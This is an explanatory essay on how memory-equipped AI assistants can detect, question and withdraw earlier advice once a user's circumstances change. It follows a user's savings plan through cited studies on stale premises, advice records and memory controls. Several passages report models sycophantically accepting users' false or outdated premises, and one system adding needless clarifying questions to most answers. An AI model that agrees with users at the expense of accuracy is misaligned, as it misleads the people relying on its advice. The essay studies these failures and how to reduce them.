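A memory system can trace the consequences of a change when it stores the change or when the user later asks a question. Claude Opus 4.7 traced them at storage time in *MEME*, and CUPMem also works this way. Both do better than methods that wait for a question, because the answering model receives the updated fact and doesn't have to connect two remarks from different months. However, this approach requires extra computation at every update.

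TRACE does no work until the assistant returns, so it uses tokens only when someone needs the result. The work grows with the length of the absence. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 73% for the shortest absence to 43% for the longest, while token use roughly doubled, from 317,000 to 665,000 per case. Dana stays away for ten weeks, and a user with many conversations on other topics would leave far more to search.

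In Tether, a language model writes the links when it updates the record, which increased the tokens used for writing by 21%. Software follows the links when the assistant answers, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond because it involves no language model. Tether never saves the unsettled status, so a result counts as valid again once everything it depends on does. When Wang and colleagues saved the status in the record instead, the assistant published 2.0% of the items with failed premises, up from 0.3%. The model writing later updates had statuses in its input that nobody had stated in conversation, and it left more of the failed items marked as valid.

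This division suits advice well, because the assistant can record the premises when it has just used them and leave the checking to software.

Missing links do much more harm than false links. When the researchers removed 10% of Tether's links, the assistant published 10.5% of the items with failed premises. When they added false links equal to 20% of the real ones, safety didn't suffer, but checks on unaffected items rose from 0.15 to 0.30 per item. A false link in Dana's record might lead to one unnecessary question about her pay, whereas a missing link could leave her following a plan that costs 600 a month more than she has. So when it's unclear whether advice depends on a fact, the model should usually record the link.

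Rechecking everything is also a nuisance. Treating every earlier result as unsettled after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. That policy would put Dana's flat checklist in doubt because of her working hours. Tether can also be too cautious. It marks a result as doubtful whenever something the result depends on has a newer version, and a successful recheck doesn't clear the doubt. An assistant built this way might ask Dana to confirm the same rent in every conversation.

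*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to calculate the penalty for discarding too much. A plan covers software that may be finished, an audit that may be valid, and a release that needs both. A notice then invalidates the audit. Each wrong decision about the software or the audit adds a penalty of 1/4, and a wrong decision about the release adds 1/2. Leaving the plan unchanged gives an average penalty of 1/4. Starting again on both the software and the audit gives an average of 1/8, because half the time it repeats finished work. Updating only the audit and the release gives no penalty.

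Accuracy scores can hide this waste. In another test of TRACE, starting from an empty memory gave 96% to 98% correct answers, even though it threw away all the information that was still valid. TRACE had similar accuracy but kept at least 92.6% of the valid information and rejected at least 98.4% of the invalid information. An assistant with an empty memory would have to ask the user for everything again.

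The link between Dana's hours and her pay is still the hardest part. The model could note what each fact depends on when it stores the fact, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the text file. In Dana's fact record, her pay figure is already expected to last until her job, hours or tax change, so on 20 April the software would have a reason to connect her free Fridays with her pay. It could then use the advice record to trace her pay to the savings plan. A model can probably list the obvious conditions for a salary, but it will have more trouble with facts whose conditions are personal, such as a gym routine that depends on a friend driving the user there.

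## Answering questions that assume old facts

Suppose the memory system has linked Dana's free Fridays to a possible drop in pay and marked her savings plan as in doubt. On 1 July she asks, "As I'm saving 600 a month, which account should I use?" She assumes the plan still holds, and an assistant can easily recommend an account without mentioning that she may no longer be able to save that much.

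### Why a corrected record is not enough

Models often accept a premise because it is in the question, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with most such requests on STALE. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. A model is therefore more likely to accept an outdated savings figure when the user writes "As I'm saving 600 a month" than when they ask "Can I still save 600 a month?"

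Asking a model directly whether a premise is sound doesn't help much, at least with small models. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tried this with 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the flawed ones 0.84.

Retrieval can also return the wrong text, because the wording of Dana's question closely matches the March advice. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 public facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The search put an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Choosing the newer of the top two results put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the top five results still contained both the outdated and current versions for 97% of questions.

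Leaving the old version in the input can make a model much less accurate. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four short statements per question, including the current answer, and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for an outdated answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The outdated answers were often true in the real world, though, so the models may have been more likely to choose them than they would be to choose an old salary.

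An assistant can even store its old advice as a fact about the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two assistants had stored after long conversations. Of the stored proposals that users had never acknowledged, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information. In Dana's case, "save 600 a month" could become "Dana saves 600 a month", and the record would seem to support her question.

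### Finding the evidence and using it

*PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants give advice that fits a user's history, including when the user has got part of it wrong. It used 100 synthetic users, each with about 42 conversations over a year, totaling roughly 160,000 tokens. Most conversations were about unrelated topics. Each user made four requests for guidance, 400 in all.

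Half of the requests contained no mistake. In a quarter, the user misremembered an event. One shopkeeper said that repairs funded by a town grant were complete, when they had only applied for the grant, and asked whether to rent more space or hire someone. In the remaining quarter, the user proposed a decision that sounded reasonable but conflicted with the long-term direction of their life. One user planned to spend a year on a research fellowship in the United States, though earlier conversations had been about staying in Kraków, caring for family and working as a generalist doctor.

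GPT-5 judged whether the answers fitted the history. For these two groups, an answer had to point out the conflict to fit. The table shows how often the answers did this.

| What the model received | GPT-5-mini, conflicting decision | GPT-5-mini, misremembered event | Claude Opus 4.6, conflicting decision | Claude Opus 4.6, misremembered event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 19% | 1% | 78% | 44% |
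| Text from the best of the main retrieval and memory methods | 42% | 8% | 89% | 57% |
| The right conversations, complete | 40% | 4% | 92% | 65% |
| A summary of the right evidence | 67% | 12% | 98% | 65% |

On conflicting decisions, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 19% to 40% when the researchers removed the irrelevant conversations, so part of the problem was finding the evidence. The score rose again, to 67%, when the model was given a summary instead of the complete conversations. It had the right evidence both times, but with the summary it didn't have to work out what several months of remarks added up to. An advice record like Dana's gives the model its premises in a similarly short form.

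When users misremembered events, GPT-5-mini rarely corrected them, even with the summary. The main reason seems to be that nothing prompted it to look for a mistake. When Yu and colleagues added a warning that the user's assumption might be wrong, the retrieval and memory systems pointed out the mistake in 60–80% of cases, up from 2–13%. When the model had to list any inconsistencies before answering, the figure rose to 87–100%. The researchers link the original failure to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

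However, all 100 of these requests contained a mistake, so the test doesn't show how often the same prompts would make a model dispute something true. Claude Opus 4.6 needed less help, but it still missed about a third of the misremembered events when it had a summary of the evidence.

### The model's own earlier answer

If Dana continues her March conversation, the model's input also contains its earlier advice. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, studied how an earlier answer affects a later one, using Qwen3.5-27B and multiple-choice exam questions. The model answered each question once. It then got the question again with a note in which "another participant" named an option, and Ni varied whether the model could see its earlier reasoning and answer. These results are for questions that the model had answered correctly only some of the time in screening:

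| First answer | Note | Outcome | Earlier answer hidden | Earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Names a wrong option | Ends up wrong | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Correct | Names a wrong option and argues for it | Ends up wrong | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Wrong | Names the correct option | Ends up correct | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong | Names the correct option and explains why | Ends up correct | 95.0% | 71.4% |

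When the model could see its earlier answer, it was less likely to accept either bad or good advice. It was also less likely to change its answer when there was no note. After adjusting for that, a correct note without an explanation still fixed 40 percentage points fewer mistakes than when the model couldn't see its earlier answer. When the note included an explanation, the remaining difference was small enough to be chance.

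The effect didn't depend much on who had written the earlier answer. Correct answers were about equally safe when Ni attributed the same text to another participant.

This test is only partly relevant to advice given weeks apart. The correct answers to its questions never changed, and the correction came from a stranger in the same exchange. Dana's savings plan may have been right in March, and the evidence against it comes from Dana herself. In a new session, the model won't see its old reply unless the memory system retrieves it, and even then it may get only the conclusion. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict how often an assistant would stick to the savings plan. They do suggest that the memory system should supply old advice with its current status, and that a correction should include the reason, so "her pay may have fallen in April" is likely to work better than "the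 plan is in doubt".

Deleting all of the assistant's earlier replies would remove this influence, but it would also remove information that later questions need. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this deletion on simulated calls to a phone company's support line. Success fell to 0% with every model because the results of earlier checks were only in the assistant's turns. The paper proposes that a separate model work out what the user wants from the user's messages alone before looking at the assistant's replies.

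In single runs on maths problems, the method got 80% right when its first step could not see the assistant's replies, but only 40% when it could. Without the method, the assistant got 60%. Telling the model to ignore the replies did not solve the problem. For Dana, these results suggest taking the premises of her question from her own messages and consulting the March advice separately.

### Repairing a draft that relies on old facts

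Dana's question states its premise, but if she asked for help planning a summer budget, the assistant could base it on her old pay without either of them mentioning it. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) define a draft as depending on a fact if changing the fact would change the draft's substance.

Checking only the claims in a draft misses many of these cases. On STALE, a GPT-5.5 checker found the outdated premise for 88% of direct questions and for all of the requests that assumed the old fact, but for only 38% of ordinary requests. Sun and He therefore built a system called StateAuditor, which also starts from what has changed and tests the draft against it:

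1. A model drafts an answer using retrieved memories.
2. One check lists the facts about the user that the question and draft rely on, and labels each one valid, stale or unknown.
3. Another check builds a timeline of the user's circumstances and compares the draft with each current value, even if the draft doesn't mention it.
4. A model proposes specific changes, such as a move from Seattle to Austin, and quotes the evidence for the old and new values. Ordinary software confirms that both quotations come from the memory and that the new one is later.
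5. If the draft relies on a stale fact, a model rewrites it and includes a one-sentence correction. If the draft relies on an unknown fact, the new version answers and then asks the user about it. Otherwise the draft stays as it is.

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts for the test on STALE. The middle column of results is for an earlier version of the system without step 4.

| Type of question | Draft | Earlier version | Full system |
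|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 45% | 74% | 72% |
| Request assuming the old fact | 17% | 66% | 71% |
| Ordinary request | 56% | 66% | 78% |
| Overall | 39.5% | 68.6% | 73.6% |

A control scored 69.2% with the same evidence and number of model calls but without the proposed changes. Most of the last improvement therefore came from identifying what had changed. But on a harder set of 120 scenarios, the system did not reliably improve results.

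The software in step 4 checks where a quotation comes from and when the user wrote it, but not what it implies. It accepted all 290 planted examples in which the newer statement did not replace the older one. For Dana, it could confirm that her remark about Fridays came after her pay figure, but not whether her pay had changed.

StateAuditor also asks too many questions. In cases with no outdated fact, it rewrote 80% of answers, mostly to add a question. Depending on the judge, 56–94% of those rewrites were unnecessary. A version that only repaired stale facts rewrote 3% of the same answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE. Sun and He recommend this version when it's important to avoid needless questions, but it wouldn't help Dana, whose pay is unknown rather than known to be outdated. The full system also added about five seconds to each answer.

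### Checking the premises before answering

Any check on a user's premises will sometimes reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods better at catching false premises were generally worse at answering normal questions. In one test with web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93.7% of false premises but accepted only 76.3% of true ones.

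False premises are also fairly uncommon: the researchers found them in about 13 of 100 real questions to a chatbot. If each question had one premise and the same error rates applied, the check would correct about 12 false premises and wrongly dispute about 21 true ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong disputes to fact-checkers that reject whatever they can't confirm.

An assistant checking a premise against a user's record needs to avoid the same mistake, because the record will often say nothing about the premise. A reasonable procedure is:

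1. **List the premises.** Take them from the user's own messages, and add any unstated fact that the answer will depend on.
2. **Compare each with the current record.** Label it true, false or unknown, taking into account the date and status of the entry. If there is no entry, the premise is unknown.
3. **Correct a false premise first.** Do this in a sentence that gives the reason, and only if the premise affects the answer.
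4. **Deal with an unknown premise openly.** Ask about it if it could change the answer, or give an answer that works either way.
5. **Answer from the current facts.** Then compare the draft with recent changes in the user's situation, in case it relies on an old fact without stating it.

For Dana's question about the account, the first two steps give:

| Premise | What the record contains | Label |
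|---|---|---|
| She is putting aside 600 a month | The advice to do so, but nothing about whether she followed it | Unknown before she asked |
| She can afford to | Pay of 3,000, in doubt since 20 April | Unknown |
| She can leave the money untouched for a year | A plan for twelve months, and a flat viewing whose outcome is unknown | Unknown |

Her question is new evidence, but she may be transferring 600 a month or just repeating the plan. Even if she is making the transfers, that doesn't mean she can afford them, because she may be borrowing or running down other savings.

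A poor reply would be: "Well done for saving 600 a month! Choose a one-year account with a high fixed rate, and you'll reach your goal of 7,200." It accepts all three premises, and Dana could lock away money she needs for rent. It would also be a mistake to reply, "You can't save 600 any more, because you now take home 2,400," since she never gave the 2,400 figure.

A better reply would be: "An easy-access account is the safest choice for now, because you can take the money out if you need it. I suggested 600 a month when you took home 3,000, but you've since moved to a four-day week. Has your pay changed? If it hasn't, and you won't need the money for a move, a fixed-term account may pay more interest." Dana can use this answer straight away, and the assistant asks about her pay because it determines whether she should still be saving 600 a month.

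## Asking, updating or withdrawing earlier advice

Dana's question about a savings account makes it easy for the assistant to check her pay. If she had come back on 1 July to ask for a recipe instead, her savings plan would be just as doubtful, but nothing in the conversation would lead to it. An assistant that suspects its earlier advice no longer holds has to decide whether and when to say so.

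### Choices after a suspected change

| Choice | What the assistant does about Dana's savings plan | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Leaves the plan as it is | She goes on saving money she needs for bills |
| Adjust silently | Uses 2,400 in later answers without mentioning it | The figure is a guess, and she doesn't know the plan has changed |
| Ask | Asks whether her pay has changed | The question turns out to be unnecessary |
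| Correct at the next relevant question | Waits until she asks about money | She may not ask for months |
| Raise it at once | Brings up the plan on 20 April, when she mentions her Fridays | She may have dealt with it already |

The assistant can combine some of these, since it can ask at once or save the question for later. It can adjust its advice without saying so when the user has nothing to undo. For example, if someone becomes vegetarian, it can start suggesting vegetarian recipes. But Dana may have set up a monthly transfer of 600, and a better answer to her next question won't stop it.

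The choice depends on how likely the change is, how much harm the old advice could do, whether the user may already have acted on it, and how much an interruption would bother them. Even a small chance of serious harm can justify interrupting. Suppose an assistant suggested ibuprofen for a user's back pain, and a month later the user asks how to store a new blood thinner. They may have stopped taking the ibuprofen weeks ago, but taking both can cause serious bleeding, so the assistant should mention the risk straight away. If a user who once asked about growing tomatoes has moved to a flat with no balcony, the assistant can wait to update its advice until they next ask about plants.

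### What a question to Dana is worth

Suppose there is a 70% chance that Dana's pay fell to 2,400 and a 30% chance that it stayed at 3,000. The 70% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often a remark like hers means a pay cut.

If the assistant leaves its advice unchanged and her pay fell, she will be 600 short each month, so the expected monthly shortfall is 0.7 × 600 = 420. If it tells her to stop saving and her pay didn't fall, she will miss out on saving 600 each month, so the expected monthly loss is 0.3 × 600 = 180. Asking her whether her pay fell avoids both, though she has to answer a question.

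The same sum shows when a question is worth asking. Let *p* be the chance of a pay cut. Without asking, the best the assistant can do is choose the option with the smaller expected loss, which is

min(600*p*, 600(1 − *p*))

An accurate answer from Dana saves her, on average, 180 a month when the chance is 70%, 12 when it is 2%, and at most 300, when the chances are even. The assistant should ask if answering is less trouble to her than the saving is worth. If the plan had been to save 6 a month instead of 600, an answer at 70% would save her only 1.80, and the assistant might as well not ask.

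This sum counts being 600 short as equally bad as failing to save 600. But a shortfall can mean a missed rent payment, while Dana can often make up for a month without saving. If a shortfall is three times as bad, telling her to stop saving is better than leaving the advice alone whenever the chance of a pay cut is above 25%. If her savings are in an easy-access account, though, she can withdraw the money and the shortfall may do little damage.

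The calculation also allows only two outcomes. If her pay fell to 2,700, she could save 300, and both "keep saving 600" and "stop saving" would be wrong. And it assumes that she is following the plan and hasn't noticed a problem, although she sees her own payslips and may have cancelled the transfer in May.

Another omission is the cost of waiting. If her pay fell in April and the assistant says nothing until July, she may make transfers in May and June that she can't afford. At 420 a month, the expected shortfall for those two months is 840. The easiest time to ask was 20 April, when she was already talking about her working hours.

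Each question may be worth asking by itself, but a user who has to confirm five facts before getting an answer will probably stop replying. StateAuditor added questions to most of the answers that needed no repair, so it would be tiresome to use. If Dana doesn't answer, the assistant still needs to give advice that is safe either way, such as pausing the transfer until she has checked her payslip.

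### When users object to reminders

Some evidence on how interruptions feel comes from users of AI companions, chatbots used for company or role-play. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users, six in an exploratory round and eight about memory. The complaints come from those eight.

One user's companion still treated a cold from weeks earlier as current. Another user would have preferred the app not to remember a passing mood at all, but said "one week is enough" if it had to. Two days after one user had been in a low mood, their companion asked "are you okay?" while they were happily singing karaoke. Someone who wanted an iced drink to cool down got a reminder not to have anything cold.

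The users also complained when a system didn't use what they had told it. One user, who had to repeat instructions for an image, also wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Others wanted to inspect and correct what it stored. Nobody objected to being asked, but the researchers rightly don't take this as support for asking every time.

Reconsider is a prompt based on the interviews. For each remembered item, the model checks whether it is still valid, whether the user has allowed this use of it, whether it would improve the reply, whether now is the right time to use it, and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user before using it.

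Two test replies show how hard this is. In one, a user who had just finished an exam wanted to celebrate. Without Reconsider, DeepSeek suggested setting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about "possibly failing", which brought them up again. In the other, a user said that "that thing" was keeping them awake, and the record contained two likely candidates, a late project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, Grok asked what they meant without mentioning either. Similarly, "Has your pay changed since you went to four days?" is a better question for Dana than "Has anything changed?" because it tells her what the assistant needs to know.

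Two LLM judges compared 400 pairs of replies from five models, with and without Reconsider. They preferred the replies with Reconsider by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, although the results for the GPT and Claude models were inconclusive. The researchers then tested two of the models again, comparing Reconsider with a prompt that kept its general conversational advice but dropped its rules about memory. The margins shrank to about 6 and 8 points, so much of the benefit may have come from the general advice.

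No users rated the replies, and the researchers wrote the test scenarios from the same eight interviews that shaped the prompt. Eight people can show that a complaint exists, but not how common it is. The interviews were also about companionship, where an assistant can usually fix an outdated memory by dropping it. But if an assistant drops Dana's old pay figure without telling her, she may still be transferring 600 a month.

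### Duties that continue after the advice

Geneticists and financial advisers have had to work out what they owe people they advised once that advice is out of date. A genetics laboratory classifies variants in a patient's DNA as, for instance, disease-causing, harmless or of uncertain significance, and new evidence may later change the classification. The patient's genes haven't changed, so this is more like Dana misreading her payslip than having her pay cut.

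*Recontacting in clinical practice* gives the example of a variant in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer. When the variant was no longer classified as disease-causing, the UK's professional body for genetic scientists sent an alert to find the people who had tested positive for it. Results like these can lead to preventive surgery, so a correction may come too late for some patients.

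Sentell and Zawati (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*, found no law that explicitly requires routine reinterpretation of genetic results, and no court that has held anyone liable for failing to recontact a patient with new findings. Professional guidelines go further. The 2015 European guidelines quoted in *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services* require a laboratory that reclassifies a variant to issue new reports and recontact the clinicians whose patients may be affected, though they don't require laboratories to reanalyse old results systematically.

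In the United States, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics expects the laboratory to tell the physician about a significant change in a test's interpretation, the physician to make reasonable efforts to reach the patient, and the patient to keep their contact details up to date. Patients should also hear before the test that its interpretation may change. An assistant could similarly tell Dana in March that the plan depends on her pay and that she should mention any change.

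Not every change justifies a message. Sentell and Zawati cite a study of people tested for hereditary cancer in which 7% had a reclassified variant, and only about 12% of those reclassifications could have significantly changed the person's care. *Recontacting in medical genetics* raises the further problem of patients who have said they don't want to hear from the clinic again.

The European rule separates looking for changes from reporting them, which seems sensible for an assistant too. The assistant doesn't have to recheck every fact about Dana each week, but once its record marks her pay as in doubt and it has traced the savings plan to that figure, it should tell her. The closest match to the BRCA1 case would be a developer discovering that an assistant had given many users the same bad advice. With a record of past advice, the developer could find those users and correct what they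 were told.

Financial advice is closer to Dana's case because clients' situations often change. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's interpretation in the Federal Register (2019), investment advisers must provide advice and monitoring over the course of the relationship. The extent of this duty depends on the scope of the relationship. The standard for brokers applies when they make a recommendation.

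In the UK, firms giving ongoing advice have carried out yearly suitability reviews, which check whether the advice still fits the client. Frost (2025) reported in *FCA reconsidering ongoing advice services rules as review findings revealed* that 22 of the largest firms had delivered these reviews in about 83% of cases. In March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed in *CP26/10* to replace the yearly review with periodic reviews based on clients' needs, and it published its final rules in *PS26/27* on 2 December 2026. From June 2027, according to the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*, firms should judge how often to review advice by considering the client's needs, characteristics and objectives. If a client complains, the ombudsman will look at how the firm weighed these factors.

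The same rules make it easier to give limited-scope advice. In *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*, Wraight (2026) describes this as a personal recommendation on a specific decision. The firm has to consider only the information relevant to that decision. The joint statement mentions suitability reviews only for ongoing advice.

In both professions, a duty to keep checking usually depends on a continuing service. A genetics laboratory has no general duty to check, but its duty to pass on a reclassification continues after the original report. An assistant without memory is like an adviser who makes a single recommendation. One that remembers Dana from March to July is closer to a continuing service, even though she never signed up for reviews, because she can reasonably expect it to connect her new hours with the plan it gave her. This is an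 analogy, since the UK rules cover regulated advice on pensions and investments and wouldn't apply to her budget.

### Revising a treatment plan over three visits

Doctors regularly have to revise a plan as symptoms change and test results come in. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested whether AMIE, a medical research system from Google, could do this. They wrote 100 cases, each with three visits. Trained actors played the patients by text chat, and each actor went through a case once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors. At the later visits, the actor reported new symptoms, treatment effects and test results.

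Between visits, AMIE keeps a summary of the patient, a list of likely diagnoses and the current plan. One part of the system talks to the patient. A slower part reads the patient's history alongside clinical guidelines, drafts four plans and merges them into one. Panels of three specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had written them:

| Share of cases rated appropriate | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
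|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan, AMIE | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Overall plan, doctors | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| Treatments, AMIE | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| Treatments, doctors | 66% | 62% | 71% |

AMIE's plans remained good as the cases changed, which is encouraging, especially since it ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. In automated tests with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the extra components around the model improved the conversations little or not at all.

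The study is a weaker test of keeping advice current than its three visits suggest. Patients returned on schedule and reported what had changed, so AMIE never had to infer a change from a passing remark. The scenarios covered weeks or months, but the actual visits were only a day or two apart, and what happened between them in the scenarios mostly concerned the patient's main complaint. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the specialists also rated how well each side remembered relevant information from earlier visits. But a plan can be right for the third visit and still leave the patient unsure whether to stop a treatment recommended at the first.

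Google has begun to test medical AI with real patients, not only actors. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes a study of AMIE with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care. Real patients may miss appointments or forget to mention a new medicine, so studies with them would better test whether an assistant notices when a plan no longer suits the patient.

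### The wording of a withdrawal

Suppose Dana replies that she has taken home 2,400 since April. The assistant now knows that the plan doesn't work, and it should withdraw it. A good withdrawal names the earlier advice and the fact that changed, then makes clear what still stands and what to do now:

"In March I suggested saving 600 a month, based on take-home pay of 3,000. On 2,400, your budget of 1,100 for rent and 1,300 for everything else still works if those costs haven't changed, but it leaves nothing to save. If you've set up a monthly transfer, I suggest pausing it for now. If the transfers since April have left you short, you could move back what you need for bills."

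The assistant names the 600 because Dana may not connect a general remark about her budget with a transfer she set up four months ago. It gives the pay figures so she can correct them if it has misunderstood. It adds the last sentence because she may already have acted on the old advice, and stopping the next transfer won't undo any harm from the earlier ones.

A reply such as "On your current income, I'd focus on covering your essentials" would be a poor substitute. It fits her new situation, but she could read it and leave the transfer running. An assistant can also withdraw too much, for example by discarding the flat-viewing checklist because of her pay cut.

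The wording should change if the advice was wrong from the start. If Dana misread her payslip in March, the assistant should tell her that the plan never worked, and they should also review the transfers from March and April. If her pay did fall in April, a long apology would only confuse her about what had happened.

While Dana's pay is still unknown, the assistant has no reason to withdraw its advice. It can suggest that she check whether her pay has changed before she makes the next transfer. If she replies that she still takes home 3,000, it should confirm that she can still afford to save 600 a month and record the date of her answer, so that it doesn't ask again next week. If it later withdraws the advice, it should record that too. If Dana understands the problem and decides to keep saving by spending less on other things, that is up to her, and the assistant shouldn't repeat the warning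 every time she mentions money.

### Unprompted contact and the missing evidence

If Dana had never come back, the assistant could have warned her only by messaging her first. Some companion apps can do this, though a daily user of the app Xingye, one of the eight people Guo and colleagues interviewed about memory, had turned its proactive messages off. There appears to be no documented case of a general-purpose assistant contacting users because its earlier advice has gone out of date. For most assistants, the earliest chance to raise a problem is therefore in the current conversation or, if that has ended, at the start of the next one, whatever the user came back to ask.

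No published study appears to have directly measured whether assistants withdraw their own earlier advice, or whether users then stop following it. Tests such as STALE measure whether an assistant resists an outdated assumption in a user's question, which is only part of keeping advice up to date. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how assistants behave on everyday tasks, comes closer because it also measures whether an assistant visibly rechecks the basis of an earlier answer after a correction, a new fact or a challenge. An assistant could still score well on this measure without telling Dana to pause her transfer.

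An assistant may also miss the problem when it rereads its March advice. On Ni's exam questions, the model corrected 8.5% of its wrong answers unprompted when its earlier reasoning was visible, compared with 21.4% when it wasn't.

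## Letting users see, correct and delete what is remembered

An assistant may overlook the problem with its March advice, but Dana sees her payslip every month. If she could look up the stored figure of 3,000, she could correct it in seconds. CUPMem could at best have used her remark about Fridays to label the figure "unknown".

Dana knows her pay better than anyone, but she may not know that the assistant still has a figure for it, or that her savings plan depends on that figure. She can also be wrong about her own past, like the shopkeeper who thought the grant-funded repairs were finished. An assistant should therefore accept her correction as a dated statement from her and check which advice it affects. But she can only correct what she can find, and an assistant stores most of what it remembers without her asking.

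### What ChatGPT stored about 65 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's memory in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The entries came from a larger collection that Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) described in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, they recruited 300 people who used their right of access under European data protection law to get their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI. Each participant had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and was paid $5 for donating their conversations.

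Dash and colleagues used data from 80 of these people, nearly all in Europe or the United States, and found memory entries for 65. The sample therefore leaves out light users. It probably also leaves out many people with something to hide, who are unlikely to sell their chats for $5.

| Finding | Share of entries | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT created the entry on its own | 96% | The user's message had no request word such as "remember" or "store" |
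| Contains personal data | 28% | GPT-4o applied the definition in European law |
| Contains psychological information | 52% | GPT-4o looked for wishes, plans, feelings, beliefs and similar |
| Grounded in what the user had said | 84% | Overlap between the entry's words and the user's history |

The 96% may be a little high, because the request words that the researchers list are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The 28% is almost certainly too low under European law, which counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data. Even "User likes Nirvana" qualifies if it is stored in the memory of a named person's account. GPT-4o seems to have picked out the more obviously identifying entries, and its labels matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time.

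About 7% of memory entries contained data that the law protects more strongly, such as details about health or religion, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI tells users it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless they ask it to. Some of these participants may have asked, but too few entries came from user requests for the training to have worked reliably.

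Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a wish, preference or goal. Dash and colleagues reasonably class these as more durable than moods, but they still go out of date. If the assistant stores "wants to move to a new flat" for Dana, the entry becomes misleading once she signs a lease.

The 84% is an average overlap in wording, which is a weak test of whether an entry is true to the conversation. It also counts earlier memories as part of the user's history, so a mistaken entry can count as support for a later one. The overlap with only the message that triggered the entry was 47%. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o judge the entries. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One entry in the last group was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT wrote after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. A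 few others in that group may have been sound, because their source was an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see.

None of these measures shows whether an entry is still true. The entry "Takes home 3,000 a month" would get full marks because Dana said exactly that in March. Karnam and colleagues report that the 300 donors had been using ChatGPT for nearly two years on average, long enough for many accurately recorded entries to become outdated.

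The study covers only the saved notes that ChatGPT wrote with its "bio" tool. It leaves out the memories ChatGPT has built in the background from past chats since 2025, and its data collection ended in January 2026, before OpenAI launched the current system. There seems to be no comparable study of these background memories, but one experiment suggests they may contain sensitive information slightly more often. When Dash and colleagues had other models write a memory for every message, instead of only the few messages ChatGPT had selected, the share of memories containing sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

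### What a visible summary leaves out

ChatGPT now shows users a summary of what it remembers. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT may also list sources below an answer, but the list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

Dana might therefore open the summary and read that she works four days a week and is saving for the year, but find no pay figure to correct. The 3,000 figure would still be in her March chat, where ChatGPT could find it. OpenAI suggests asking the model for more detail about a particular area, so Dana could ask, "What do you think I take home each month?" But the reply depends on what the system retrieves and may miss a copy of the old figure stored elsewhere.

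Some users preferred the old list of separate notes. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one person had used the notes as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change very disruptive. One complaint doesn't show how many people agree, but the list did help keep facts current, because each fact had its own line and a user could delete one without touching the rest.

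Claude's memory is closer to such a list. Anthropic says users can see everything Claude remembers, sorted by topic. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, which are not in the list, but it links to the ones it refers to. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says users can read Gemini's summary in the settings or by asking "What do you know about me?" Gemini can also use saved instructions and, with permission, apps such as Gmail.

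### Controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The controls vary by plan and region. These are the main ones that the three companies described in late 2026:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Edit the summary, or say so in a chat | Edit a topic, or say so in a chat | Edit the summary |
| Delete | Delete the item and every source that contains it | Delete individual topics | Delete items in the summary, or the chat they came from |
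| Switch off | Turn memory off, with or without deleting the summary | Pause memory, or reset it and delete everything | Turn off the summary or the use of past chats |
| Chat without adding to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

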